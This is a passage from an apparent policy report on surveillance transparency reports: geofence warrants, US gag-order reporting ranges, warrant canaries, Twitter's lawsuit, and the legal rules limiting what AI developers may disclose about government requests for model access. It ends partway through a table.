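Fung and colleagues found a similar sequence in other fields. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, a chapter of their book, describes how disclosure rules typically follow a crisis, such as the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Legislators write the rules hurriedly, as a compromise, and tend to neglect them once the crisis leaves the news. The 2026 disputes over AI models could likewise lead to a new form of reporting. If it followed this pattern, its first version would probably have serious gaps, and developers would face less pressure to fix them later.

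### What followed Google's geofence counts

The geofence warrants offer a better test, because Google published a specific number and several important changes followed.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes how one of these warrants worked. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant covering the area within 150 metres of the building. Google first gave them anonymous location records for 19 users who had been in that area within half an hour of the robbery. Police chose nine of these users, received more of their location records, and then asked for the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom federal prosecutors charged with the robbery.

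Chatrie's case also produced the first figures. In December 2019 Google gave the trial court growth rates for geofence warrants, but not yearly counts. A year later, a coalition of more than fifty civil society groups wrote to the company. In the letter, the Brennan Center's *Need for Improved Transparency on “Geofence” and “Keyword Warrants”* (2020), they said Google's limited disclosure had been "indispensable in building public awareness" and asked for regular, detailed counts, which they called "vital ammunition".

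Google published the counts on August 19, 2021. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group that had signed the letter, said the release followed the coalition's campaign. Federal agencies accounted for 4% of the warrants, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in beSpacific's *Google says geofence warrants make up one-quarter of all US demands* (2021). The rest came from state and local authorities, so campaigners could see that state legislatures and courts mattered more than Congress for this practice.

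Journalists soon used Google's figures to check California's records. The state's justice department keeps a public database of geofence warrants. In November, The Markup's *Thousands of geofence warrants appear to be missing* (2021) compared the database with Google's count for the state and found a large gap. Google said part of the gap might come from warrants that California courts issued to agencies outside the state, which Google's count includes but the database does not. Journalists could not have made this comparison without Google's count, which makes it the clearest effect of publication in this case.

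#### Google's objections and its change to location storage

Google began to resist geofence warrants more strongly in 2022. According to its Supreme Court brief (Google, 2026), the company has since objected to more than 3,000 on constitutional grounds. It would write to the police explaining why a warrant was too broad and refusing to comply with it as written. In more than 2,500 cases the police never replied, effectively withdrawing the warrant.

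Some of the warrants were very broad. One covered seven areas of Albuquerque, New Mexico, and would have included more than 3,000 users, over 1,000 of them at a funeral service. It would not have included the main suspect, because he had never switched on the location feature. Police withdrew the warrant after Google asked a court to cancel it. A judge cancelled another warrant that covered 25 square miles around Vail and Aspen, Colorado, including almost 80 hotels.

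Google says it began objecting to geofence warrants after the trial court's 2022 decision in Chatrie's case, the first by a federal court to hold such a warrant unconstitutional. The court found that police had not shown probable cause to search each person the warrant covered. The ruling is a better explanation for Google's new policy than the published warrant counts, because the flaw the court found does not depend on how many other warrants Google has received.

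The larger change came in December 2023, when Google announced that it would store users' location history on their own devices instead of its servers. It would also encrypt backups so that Google could not read them, and delete the data by default after three months instead of eighteen. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Location Data Move Will Reshape Geofence Warrant Use* (2023) pointed out that these changes would affect police work well before the appeals courts ruled on whether geofence warrants were legal. Google finished moving the data in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for location history.

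A Google employee who was not authorised to speak publicly told Forbes that one purpose of the change was to end these searches, and also mentioned the general privacy benefits of encryption (reposted by BarkGrowlBite, 2023). EFF had been asking Google to make such a change for years.

This is good evidence that the warrants influenced Google, but much weaker evidence that publishing the counts did. Google already knew how many warrants it was receiving and had to pay for the staff and lawyers who dealt with them. Publication may have added pressure by giving campaigners a striking number. Showing that publication made the difference would require something like an internal Google document that mentions the public reaction to the 2021 figures.

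#### The Supreme Court's ruling

Chatrie appealed, and in 2024 a panel of the federal appeals court ruled that police had not conducted a search, because he had voluntarily shared two hours of location data with Google. The full court then split evenly on the question.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that police conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment when they obtain this kind of data. It left the lower court to decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid. The Court cited Google's 2021 publication as background, to show how quickly police had adopted the technique. It based its reasoning on a 2018 decision that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in records of their movements. The Court said Google's data was even more precise than the phone company records in the earlier case.

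The ruling would probably have been the same without the published counts. They helped the justices describe a widespread practice, but the legal question was the same for one warrant as for 11,000. The latest annual figure in the opinion was for 2020, six years before the decision.

### How companies changed

The evidence that reports changed companies is stronger, partly because a company can improve its own report without anyone else's agreement. For example, EFF criticised Verizon in 2017 in an annual review of how companies respond to government demands. According to Ballard and Parsons, Verizon then added to its reports a commitment to tell customers when someone requests their information, unless the law forbids it. The change answered a specific criticism, so it was probably not a coincidence.

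TekSavvy, a small Canadian internet provider, published its first report as an open letter answering questions from critics, including Parsons. It answered more of their questions in later reports and changed some of its policies as a result. In Latin America, local versions of EFF's review led to more discussion between companies and campaigners and to better reports, according to Ross.

Most of these improvements changed what companies told people. They required much less of companies than Google's change to its location service did, and companies benefited from them. Reid, Ringel and Pendleton's *Transparency reports as CSR reports*, as summarised by Furl, argues that technology companies use transparency reports, like social responsibility reports, to appear legitimate to customers, investors and governments. A company with that motive has more reason to fix a flaw that critics have noticed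 than to disclose one they have missed.

Public pressure did not make every company more transparent. Telus, a large Canadian telephone company, published reports regularly but never added much detail. Its competitor Bell Canada published none. Vodafone produced a long and unusually informative account of surveillance law in the countries where it operated, but by 2020 it had not issued a new disclosure statement in five years. Ranking Digital Rights, a group that grades technology companies, found in its latest review that the transparency of the twelve telecommunications companies it covered had declined over time. It suspects state ownership is one reason, because many of these companies operate under national licences that can restrict what they publish.

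New legal duties can also weaken voluntary reporting. The European Union, India, Japan and the United Kingdom now require some technology companies to publish other kinds of transparency reports, which seldom cover government demands. Ross heard that this work has reduced support for the voluntary reports in some companies, especially where there are few staff, and strengthened the habit of publishing in others. An AI developer that must already publish safety frameworks and incident reports could react either way to a request for another report.

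### What readers can learn from the reports

Ballard and Parsons studied how well the reports inform people outside the company. They examined every report that thirteen telecommunications companies had published by June 2020. Six of the companies were Canadian, four were American and three operated in the United Kingdom. They scored each company on five criteria. A company fully met a criterion if it satisfied at least 75% of the items under it, and failed if it satisfied less than 50%.

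| Criterion | What the company had to do | Fully met | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granular | Separate the types of request and give the number of requests, how many led to disclosure, and how many customers they affected | 3 | 2 |
| Available | Publish regularly and keep past reports on one page | 7 | 2 |
| Confirmable | Promise to notify customers and give them ways to ask questions or take action | 2 | 5 |
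| Internal signalling | Explain how the company handles requests and why, and connect this to its privacy policy | 5 | 3 |
| External signalling | Explain the laws and procedures governments use, in every country where the company operates | 9 | 1 |

Companies were best at explaining the law and worst at helping individual customers find out whether a request affected them. Only Rogers and TekSavvy, both Canadian, fully met the "confirmable" criterion, and no company fully met all five criteria.

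Transparency reports in the three countries had different weaknesses. American companies tended to publish detailed numbers regularly, but gave customers few ways to learn more. Several Canadian companies did more for customers but published weaker statistics. British law prevented companies from publishing figures on interception warrants, and they wrote at length about their legal obligations. Ballard and Parsons suggest the restriction may have encouraged these explanations. An AI developer that cannot give numbers for classified requests could similarly explain which agencies may make them and how it decides whether to agree.

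Two Canadian companies, Shaw and Videotron, gave their figures in ranges of 0–100. Ballard and Parsons called this an illusion of transparency because the ranges, like those from OpenAI and Anthropic, include zero. Shaw and Videotron chose to use ranges, unlike the American companies that must use them for national security demands. They cited voluntary government guidelines that they otherwise did not fully follow.

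A high score does not show that a report had any effect. Ballard and Parsons say they did not examine whether the better reports made companies or governments more accountable, and leave that question to later research.

#### Who reads them

The main readers of transparency reports are specialists. According to Ross, the figures are most useful to campaign groups, journalists and academics. Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights organisation, uses them to assess government demands in its annual review of digital rights across Africa. Other groups cite them in lawsuits and when questioning companies.

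Companies see little of how others use their transparency reports. At the Global Network Initiative's meeting in 2026, some companies said that hardly anyone from civil society contacted them after they published a report, and participants from several sectors had the impression that outsiders were reading the reports less closely than before. The campaigners at the meeting said they still relied on the reports. The companies and the campaigners could both be right, because an organisation can cite a company's figures in court without telling the company.

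Campaign groups also have less time to respond. Ross mentions lost funding, political attacks and the growing number of mandatory reports that the same few people have to read. When they don't respond, company staff who want to keep publishing have to persuade their managers that somebody uses the results. Ross suggests that campaigners could help by telling companies when they have used a report.

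These accounts come from people who produce or work with transparency reports, and who are likely to think the reports matter. Neither Ross nor Ballard and Parsons tested what ordinary customers learn from them. Researchers could test this by showing a company's report to some customers but not others, then asking both groups how often the government seeks data and how the company responds.

*Does Transparency Improve Governance?* (Fung and Kosack, 2014) reviewed sixteen experiments on other types of disclosure, in which programmes gave people information about public services and government. Some programmes worked very well and others had little effect. Programmes did better when people could act without much coordination, officials did not resist, and few steps separated the information from the result. Surveillance reports meet none of these conditions, since a customer who objects to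 a type of warrant has to organise with others, overcome opposition from the police and wait for a court or legislature to act.

Disclosure can change an institution's behavior even when the public ignores it. Allen Kachalia of Johns Hopkins Medicine said at New America's event that patients rarely look up the quality figures hospitals publish, but that publishing them gives hospitals a reason to improve. Hospital managers know that their peers and regulators will see a bad number. Reporting could similarly affect which requests an AI developer grants or refuses, especially if its employees and competitors read the report.

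### When a published number led to action

The geofence counts were useful because they isolated one disputed practice. Until August 2021, Google reported geofence warrants only as part of its total for all US warrants, so readers couldn't tell that as many as a quarter of the warrants in that total started without a suspect. A single total for model-access requests would hide disputed practices in the same way.

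The people who received the counts had asked for them and knew how to use them. *Full Disclosure* concludes that transparency works only if its users have "the will, capacity, and cognitive tools" to make better choices, according to *Sunlight Solution*, a review of the book in The American Prospect. The groups that wrote to Google in 2020 had all of these, and three of the groups later joined the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) in a Supreme Court brief supporting Chatrie. There is no comparable group of regular readers yet for reports on requests for AI models, but the senators, reporters and employees who have been seeking the Pentagon's contracts could become one.

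A number is also more likely to lead to action if readers can see what should happen next. The Ash Center's *Does Transparency Improve Governance?* reports that in Fung and Kosack's sixteen experiments, information worked better when it was easy to understand and suggested a clear course of action. Verizon's critics wanted one specific promise, and The Markup's reporters could ask California officials about particular missing records. But a reader who learns that a developer received between 0 and 99 national security demands can ask only for a more precise number.

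Sometimes the wording of a request suggests what to do better than a count of requests does. Critics of OpenAI's Pentagon contract could object to the phrase "unconstrained monitoring" because the company had quoted it, and the company later tightened the wording. They could not have objected to the phrase if OpenAI had published only a table recording one new military agreement.

Finally, somebody must have the power to act on what a report reveals. Google could stop most geofence searches without waiting for Congress or the courts, by moving the location data to where Google could not access it. It then had nothing to hand over, so it did not need to refuse each warrant. An AI developer has no equivalent for many model-access requests, because it can always retrain its own model or loosen a safeguard. Officials will know this, so the developer has to keep refusing for as long as they keep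 asking.

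## How gag orders limited surveillance reports

Until 2014, the US government classified even the total number of national security letters and FISA orders a company received. That year, the Justice Department allowed Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo to publish totals in broad ranges. The USA FREEDOM Act added more formats in 2015, and OpenAI and Anthropic now have to use one of them.

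### The four permitted formats

Section 1874 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code lets a company under a gag order choose among four reporting formats. A company that wants to report its counts in narrower ranges must merge categories, and to use the narrowest ranges, it must also publish less often.

| Size of range | Frequency | What the company counts | Delay after the period ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Half-yearly | NSLs, FISA demands for content, and FISA orders for non-content data, separately; also the selectors targeted by each, with some non-content selectors split by legal authority | None for NSLs; at least 180 days for FISA |
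| 500 | Half-yearly | The same categories, without the split by legal authority | None for NSLs; at least 180 days for FISA |
| 250 | Half-yearly | All demands combined, and all selectors combined | None |
| 100 | Yearly | All demands combined, and all selectors combined | At least one year |

A selector is an identifier that the government targets, such as an email address. One person can have several.

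Under the 1,000 and 500 formats, a company that receives its first FISA order or directive for a platform, product or service must leave that demand out of its reports for 540 days. An upgrade to an existing public product does not count as a new product. The 250 and 100 formats have no such delay, probably because a combined total reveals less about any one kind of surveillance.

The government and a company may also agree on some other form of publication. Prelogar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the largest providers have asked the FBI for permission to publish more detail, but argue that the law does not require the government to agree and gives judges no workable standard for deciding when it should.

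### A worked example

Suppose a company launches a chatbot. On March 1, 2025, it receives three national security letters (NSLs), each about one account, and its first FISA directive, for conversations from two other accounts. Each account has one selector. The company publishes half-yearly reports on January 1 and July 1.

If the company uses the 1,000 format, its July 2025 report gives 0–999 for NSLs and 0–999 for the selectors they targeted. The report must also give a range for FISA demands for content, but that range covers a period before the directive arrived. Because the chatbot is new, the company must wait until August 23, 2026 to count the directive. For an established product, it could do so in its January 2026 report.

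| Format | What the company publishes | When it can first count the directive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0–999 in every category | August 23, 2026 |
| 500 | 0–499 in every category | August 23, 2026 |
| 250 | 0–249 demands, 0–249 selectors | July 1, 2025 |
| 100 | 0–99 demands, 0–99 selectors | After the end of 2026, in its report for 2025 |

The company would have published the same ranges if it had received 90 demands for 90 accounts instead of four demands for five. The lowest range always starts at zero and extends to at least 99, so the company's yearly figure would change only with the hundredth demand.

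The FBI wanted the lowest range to include zero. In a separate opinion in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland*, Judge Lawrence VanDyke summarised the bureau's reasoning that if the lowest range started at one, a foreign adversary could tell whether the government was collecting data from a platform or had recently started to.

In this example the 540-day wait does not change the published figure, because the company reports 0–999 FISA demands both before and after it counts the directive. The wait matters when the first demands on a new service are large enough to move a figure into the next range. This could happen with the count of selectors, since one directive can cover many of them.

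### What the ranges reveal about OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's range of 0–249 for the second half of 2025 fits the 250 format, and Anthropic's 0–99 for 2024 fits the 100 format. OpenAI can publish sooner, but Anthropic's figure is more precise. Over a full year, OpenAI could receive 498 demands, 249 in each half, and still report the lowest range both times, while Anthropic could receive no more than 99 and still report its lowest range.

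Both formats combine NSLs with FISA demands, so a reader cannot tell whether any demands that OpenAI or Anthropic received sought what people had typed into a chatbot or only customer records.

The ranges can also hide rapid growth. OpenAI's ordinary user-data requests rose elevenfold in eighteen months. If its national security demands had risen as fast, from 20 to 220 per half-year, it would have reported the same range, 0–249, each time.

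### May a company say that it received nothing?

A company that has never received a national security demand is allowed to say so. Section 1874 covers only companies "subject to a nondisclosure requirement", and Prelogar and colleagues told the Supreme Court that the restrictions do not apply to anyone else.

Twitter's *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2016) says that government officials at first barred providers from reporting even zero demands. According to the complaint, officials later conceded that a provider that received none in a six-month period could say so, because there was nothing to classify. Just Security's *US Government Makes Slight Concession in Twitter's Warrant-Canary Suit* described a narrower concession that covered only some companies and came with significant qualifications.

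The difference matters for a company that received a demand years ago, is still under a gag order, and has received nothing since. Twitter's reading would let such a company report zero for the latest period. The law is clearer for a company that has received some kinds of demand but not others. The appeals court in Twitter's case said that a company with four FISA orders and no NSLs could not reveal that it had no NSLs.

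Some companies have apparently reported zeros anyway. Twitter told the court that several providers had reported zero orders of a particular kind, though they had presumably received some FISA orders, and that it knew of no government objection. Adobe, Cisco, Automattic, Wickr and Nest each reported zero national security demands for at least one period.

If OpenAI or Anthropic had never received a demand, it could say "none" instead of giving a range. But a cautious company might give a range from the start, because a later change from "none" to "0–99" would reveal that it had received a demand.

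### Warrant canaries

Some companies want to send that signal through a warrant canary, which EFF defines as a regularly published statement that a company has not received a type of secret demand that it could not legally disclose. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground, which fell ill from carbon monoxide before the miners did.

The legal theory has three steps:

1. A gag order can stop a company from revealing a demand.
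2. Once the demand arrives, repeating the canary would be a lie.
3. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, so the company can stop publishing the statement and let readers draw their own conclusion.

Step 3 is the weak point because a judge might accept that the government cannot force a company to lie, yet still treat removing a canary as a deliberate disclosure. EFF's *What is a warrant canary?* argues that canaries are legal but acknowledges that no court had upheld one. EFF also knew of no court that had upheld compelled false speech.

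Security experts have been sceptical of warrant canaries. *Warrant canaries, security theater, and you* quotes Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, as saying in 2014 that every lawyer his team had consulted thought a canary would not work. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, said he could imagine a secret warrant that specifically prohibited triggering the canary. However, *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* argued in the same period that such measures could make lawsuits over NSL gag orders obsolete before the courts decided them, though courts continued to decide such cases for years, including Twitter's.

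Reddit's canary is the best-known example. Just Security's *warrant canary* page records that Reddit included one in the transparency report it published in January 2015. Reddit left it out of its next annual report, in March 2016, and its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told users that he had been advised not to say anything either way. Many readers concluded that Reddit had received a secret demand, but they could not learn what kind it was, how many users it affected, or whether Reddit's lawyers had simply become more cautious.

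Riseup, an email provider for activists, let its canary lapse in late 2016. Some users feared that the government had gained broad access to the service. In February 2017 Riseup explained that it had received two sealed FBI warrants, one about an extortion ring and the other about ransomware. Riseup had worded the canary so broadly that ordinary criminal warrants triggered it, and users could tell from the lapse that there had been a secret demand, but not how narrow the demand was.

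Canaries also cause false alarms when a company misses an update or rewrites its report. EFF and several partners ran Canary Watch, a site that tracked canaries, but closed it in 2016, partly because changes were so hard to interpret. A canary can normally give only one warning, because after a company removes it, the canary can't signal later demands.

A warrant canary may be illegal outside the United States. The Open University's *Resisting Access Requests* warns that Australian law does not allow canaries for several types of warrant. For some warrants, Australia forbids people to disclose either that one exists or that none does, so publishing a canary is an offence, as is removing it.

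### Twitter's attempt to publish more

On April 1, 2014, Twitter sent the FBI a two-page draft report on the national security demands it had received in the second half of 2013. The draft gave exact numbers, including any zeros, and ranges much narrower than the government allowed (1–99 for each main type of demand and 1–24 for all of them combined). Twitter wanted to compare its totals with those of the five companies that had received the Justice Department's letter, and to describe how exposed its users were overall.

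The FBI took five months to reply. It said that exact numbers, fractions, percentages and breakdowns by type were classified, and returned the draft with those parts blacked out. But it saw "significant room" for Twitter to put the numbers in context, for example by telling users that surveillance had affected "only an infinitesimally small percentage" of them.

Twitter sued the government in October 2014, arguing that officials spoke publicly about surveillance while stopping companies from giving their own account. It said that a count of orders would reveal nothing about whom the government was watching, because Twitter had more than 310 million active users by 2016. It also complained that the government would not say when, if ever, Twitter could publish the figures, and it feared prosecution under the Espionage Act if it published them without permission.

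#### The secret evidence

The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, at first refused to rule for the government, because its evidence did not show that the redactions were narrow enough. She also ordered officials to continue security clearance checks on two of Twitter's outside lawyers so they could see the classified material.

One of them, Lee Rubin, passed his background check, but the FBI still would not show him the file. It said that helping a private company sue the government was not a government function, so he had no "need to know". Attorney General William Barr then invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows the government to withhold evidence that would endanger national security.

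In 2019 the government gave the judge a more detailed classified declaration, which Twitter's lawyers never saw. It changed her mind, and she ruled for the government in April 2020.

#### The appeals court's reasoning

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* on March 6, 2023. Both sides had asked for a different legal test, but the court applied strict scrutiny, which it called the most demanding test in constitutional law. The government had to show that its restriction was narrowly tailored to protect a compelling interest.

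Neither side disputed that national security was a compelling interest, so the case depended on whether the limits on disclosure were narrowly tailored to protect it. The judges accepted the FBI's argument that detailed counts would show adversaries which communication channels to avoid and which to use. They also agreed that the FBI could consider what other companies would publish if Twitter won. They relied "principally" on the classified declarations, which they could not describe.

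Twitter also argued that the government had used the wrong procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor who wanted to suppress a film to go to court promptly and justify doing so. The Ninth Circuit held that those safeguards did not apply to Twitter, because it knew about the demands only from taking part in a confidential government process. It compared Twitter to a grand jury witness, who may later describe their own testimony but can be barred from revealing what another witness said.

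VanDyke agreed with the result but thought the FBI's unclassified declaration was enough to justify it. His opinion partly addresses the objection that the case was decided on secret evidence, since anyone can read that declaration. But he also gave great weight to the government's judgment about what would harm national security, the same judgment Twitter wanted to contest.

#### The critics and the Supreme Court

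EFF called the decision a "new low in judicial deference". It contrasted the ruling with the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War despite government warnings of serious harm. EFF argued that a company forced to take part in surveillance should not have weaker speech rights than a newspaper, and worried that courts would extend the ruling beyond national security.

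The FBI's argument is most convincing for small services. If a messaging app with a few thousand users went from reporting zero demands to reporting one, a spy who used it would have good reason to leave. A user would learn far less about their own risk from a combined range of 1–24 on a platform as large as Twitter. The range would still reveal that the government was making demands there, which the FBI also wanted to hide. Without the classified declarations, outsiders cannot judge how much damage this would do.

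X Corp., formerly Twitter, asked the Supreme Court in September 2023 to decide whether the *Freedman* safeguards applied and whether the restriction had to pass a harder test than strict scrutiny. EFF filed a brief in support. On January 8, 2024, almost ten years after Twitter submitted its two pages, the Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*. That left the Ninth Circuit's ruling binding on federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, though it does not mean that the justices agreed with the ruling.

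In early 2017, during the lawsuit, Twitter published two NSLs after the FBI lifted their gag orders. Twitter said it was using the USA FREEDOM Act's procedures to seek the release of similar letters. A company can therefore sometimes publish the text of an NSL even when it cannot say how many it has received.

### Push notifications

Gag orders can also hide an entire method of surveillance. Many phone apps send alerts, such as news headlines or new messages, through Apple's or Google's servers. Each app on a phone has a push token, a code that tells the server where to deliver its alerts. Investigators who get a token from an app's developer can ask Apple or Google which account it belongs to. The companies may also have records of which app sent an alert and when, and sometimes the alert's unencrypted text.

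In December 2023, Senator Ron Wyden revealed in a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland that governments were demanding smartphone push notification records from Apple and Google. His office had received a tip in spring 2022 that foreign agencies were doing so. His staff asked both companies, which said that the US government restricted what they could disclose about the practice. Wyden asked the Justice Department to let them discuss it publicly.

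Apple then confirmed that the federal government had prohibited it from sharing any information about these requests. It said it could now describe them in its transparency reports because the method had become public. Google said its published totals already included such requests. That may well be true, but readers could not have known from the totals that some of the demands concerned push notifications.

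Within about a week of Wyden's letter, Apple also changed its guidelines for US law enforcement to require a judge's approval for push-notification data, where a subpoena had been enough before. It later began to publish separate counts of push-token requests. Disclosure probably caused these changes, since they came quickly and addressed the specific practice Wyden had described. But the disclosure came from a senator who had received a tip, more than a decade after the first transparency reports.

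### Britain's rules and the secret notice to Apple

British companies face a stricter rule on interception warrants, which authorise the government to obtain the content of communications. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 makes it a crime for a telecommunications company to reveal that it has received one, punishable by up to five years in prison. A company may disclose the number of warrants it has received only under regulations made by a minister. Companies can also discuss warrants in general terms, as the British companies that Ballard and Parsons studied did. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the system, publishes national totals that do not identify individual companies.

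The same Act lets the government order a company to change its product. A technical capability notice requires a company to keep the ability to assist with surveillance, which can include removing encryption that the company has applied. The company needs the government's permission to reveal that the notice exists.

In February 2025, The Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly served such a notice on Apple in January. The notice reportedly required access to data that users anywhere in the world had protected with Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups so that even Apple cannot read them. A transparency report that counted requests for user data would not have included the notice, because it sought a permanent means of access and named no account.

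Apple would not confirm the notice. Two weeks after the Post's report, it stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and said that it had never built a back door into its products and never would. It could not tell customers why it had withdrawn the feature. Wyden and four other members of Congress wrote in March that Apple had said British law would also bar it from telling Congress if it received such a notice.

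Apple challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance and can sit in secret. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case confidential. On April 7, 2025, the tribunal refused, ruling that publishing the bare details would not harm national security. It confirmed that Apple had brought a claim over a technical capability notice, but did not confirm whether press reports about the notice were accurate.

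That August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access that would have affected Americans. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new notice in September, limited to the data of British users. The Home Office would neither confirm nor deny the new notice. The public learned of both notices from the press, and it was a foreign official who announced that Britain had backed down on the first.

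### Section 702 and proposals to limit gag orders

Some of the demands counted in the American reporting ranges are made under section 702 of FISA, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad by sending directives to US companies. A court approves the general procedures each year, but officials choose each target without a separate court order.

In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that can receive these directives. The U.S. Code now includes service providers with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. It excludes entities that serve mainly as homes, hotels, restaurants or community facilities. A data centre that hosts a chatbot could plausibly be covered even if it has no dealings with the chatbot's users. If it received a directive, it would have to follow the same reporting rules as the chatbot's developer.

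The 2024 law also scheduled section 702 for repeal in April 2026 unless Congress extended it. Section 1874, in a different part of FISA, has no expiry date. Its reporting ranges therefore do not depend on whether section 702 is extended, and they also cover NSLs and other kinds of FISA order.

Most proposals to limit gag orders concern ordinary criminal investigations. Under current law, a judge can order a company to keep a warrant secret for as long as the judge thinks appropriate. The NDO (nondisclosure order) Fairness Act would require judges to explain in writing why secrecy is necessary and would limit how long orders last, though prosecutors could ask for extensions. The House passed versions in 2022 and 2023, but the Senate passed neither.

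Such a law would let more customers eventually learn of a demand for their data. It would have little effect on published totals, which can already include criminal warrants that come with gag orders. OpenAI or Anthropic could replace its range with an exact number of national security demands only if Congress amended section 1874 or the government agreed to an exception.

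## Which secrecy rules would apply to requests for models

The gag rules on requests for user data do not cover most requests for models. Section 1874 of the U.S. Code applies to a company that has received a FISA order, a FISA directive or a national security letter. In ordinary criminal cases, gag orders cover warrants, subpoenas and court orders for customers' data. Neither the Pentagon's "any lawful use" proposal nor the request to limit GPT-5.6 took any of these forms.

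A request for a model could overlap with a surveillance order in one situation. A directive under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can require a company to give whatever assistance the government needs to collect communications. If an agency used a directive to make a developer alter a chatbot so that officials could collect conversations, the developer would have to keep the alteration secret too.

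Section 1874 also lets a company under a gag order publish "0–99" without asking anyone. No statute gives similar permission for model-access requests, so a developer has to work out what it can publish from several other sets of rules, some of which bind only officials.

### Classification and clearances

Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, lets authorised officials classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, if its release could be expected to damage national security. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as military plans or intelligence methods. Officials may not classify something to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment. They may classify a collection of unclassified facts if the facts reveal more together than separately, so they could classify a table of requests that are each harmless alone.

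Classification rules bind a developer mainly through its facility clearance, which it needs for classified work and gets only by accepting the government's security rules. Each classified contract comes with a specification of what the company must protect. The rules also restrict what the company publishes about the unclassified parts of the contract, but they have long exempted basic facts, such as the contract's existence and general subject, unless those facts are themselves secret. Prosecutors can use the Espionage Act against people who leak defence secrets, including people without a clearance.

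Officials may share classified information only with people who have a clearance and need to know it. So if an official phones an uncleared product manager to ask for a two-week delay, either the request is unclassified or the official has broken the rules. A cleared company that thinks officials have classified information wrongly can challenge the decision, but it must keep the information secret in the meantime.

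### The Pentagon's disclosure clause

Defence contracts can restrict disclosure even when the work is unclassified. A standard clause in the Pentagon's procurement rules, DFARS 252.204-7000 (*Disclosure of Information*), forbids a contractor to release "any unclassified information" about the contract or a related programme to anyone outside the company, unless the contracting officer has approved the release in writing, the information is already public, or the Pentagon has formally determined that it comes from fundamental research.

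A contractor must request approval at least 10 business days before a release and specify what it wants to release, in what medium and why. The clause does not set a deadline for the officer to answer or specify grounds for refusal. The contractor must also impose a similar rule on its subcontractors, so the clause can bind a developer that supplies its model through another company and never deals with the Pentagon directly.

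Read literally, the clause would stop a developer from counting even one request in a published total or mentioning it in a letter to a senator. A separate law protects employees of defence contractors who report lawbreaking or gross waste to Congress, but it does not authorise a company to publish routine statistics.

Only some agreements contain the clause. DFARS's *204.404-70 Additional contract clauses* requires contracting officers to use it when the contractor will handle unclassified information that "may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public". The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are "other transactions", a type of deal outside the ordinary procurement rules, so the clause binds the two companies only if their agreements include it. Some defence companies use adapted versions, such as the one in Textron Systems' *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses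 Incorporated Into Agreement*, which replaces "contract" with "agreement".

A developer also has to check which version of the clause it signed. The Department of Defense's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* lists a February 3, 2026 revision to the rules on when contracting officers use the clause.

### Confidentiality agreements

An ordinary confidentiality agreement covers whatever the parties choose and binds only those who sign it. A company that breaks one risks being sued and losing a customer, but it does not normally face criminal charges. Most agreements exclude information that is already public and allow disclosures required by law.

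Developers often want confidentiality agreements as much as agencies do, because government testers may see unreleased models and their flaws. A developer that plans to publish a report could ask for an exception before it signs. For example, the agreement could let it publish the agency's name, the date and the type of request, but not the test results.

Several other secrecy laws apply to officials and not to the company. Federal procurement law bars officials from revealing a company's bid before they award the contract, but expressly leaves the company free to disclose its own bid. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to leak confidential business information they receive through their work. An official may therefore be right to refuse to discuss a negotiation the company could lawfully describe.

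### Export-control directives

Anthropic announced the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the day it arrived, and the government is not known to have objected to the announcement. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. The firm compares the directive with the department's "is informed" letters, in which the department tells one company that it needs a licence to export a particular product.

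The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires officials to keep confidential much of what companies submit in licence applications. It has no general ban on companies revealing that they received a letter from the government. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, told investors about such a letter in August 2022, five days after receiving it.

The government's reasons for an order may be harder to publish than the order itself. The June directive did not disclose the security concern behind it, according to the senators' August letter, which Senator Mark Warner's office released. If such a concern came from classified tests, a developer could publish the order and its effects but not the evidence.

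### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the president require companies to accept certain defence orders and fill them first. Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that whether such an order was legal would depend on what the government demanded, and that the law's ambiguities could help either side.

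An order under the Act is not automatically secret. A "rated order", which a company must put ahead of its other business, has to include a statement that it is rated. In contract terms posted by Colonna's Shipyard (2024), that statement and the Pentagon's disclosure clause appear next to each other as separate terms. Without the clause, the priority rating alone would not have barred the supplier from disclosing the order.

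The Act has a confidentiality provision, but it protects information that the government collects from companies under its investigative powers. In 2023, President Biden used those powers to order developers to report on their most powerful models. The order was public, but the provision protected the companies' answers.

A threat to use the Act is not an order, and nothing in the Act bars a company from revealing such a threat. Even so, the public learned of Hegseth's threat from anonymous sources.

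### Four requests under these rules

Suppose an American developer receives four requests in the same half-year.

| Request | What could restrict the developer | What it could publish |
|---|---|---|
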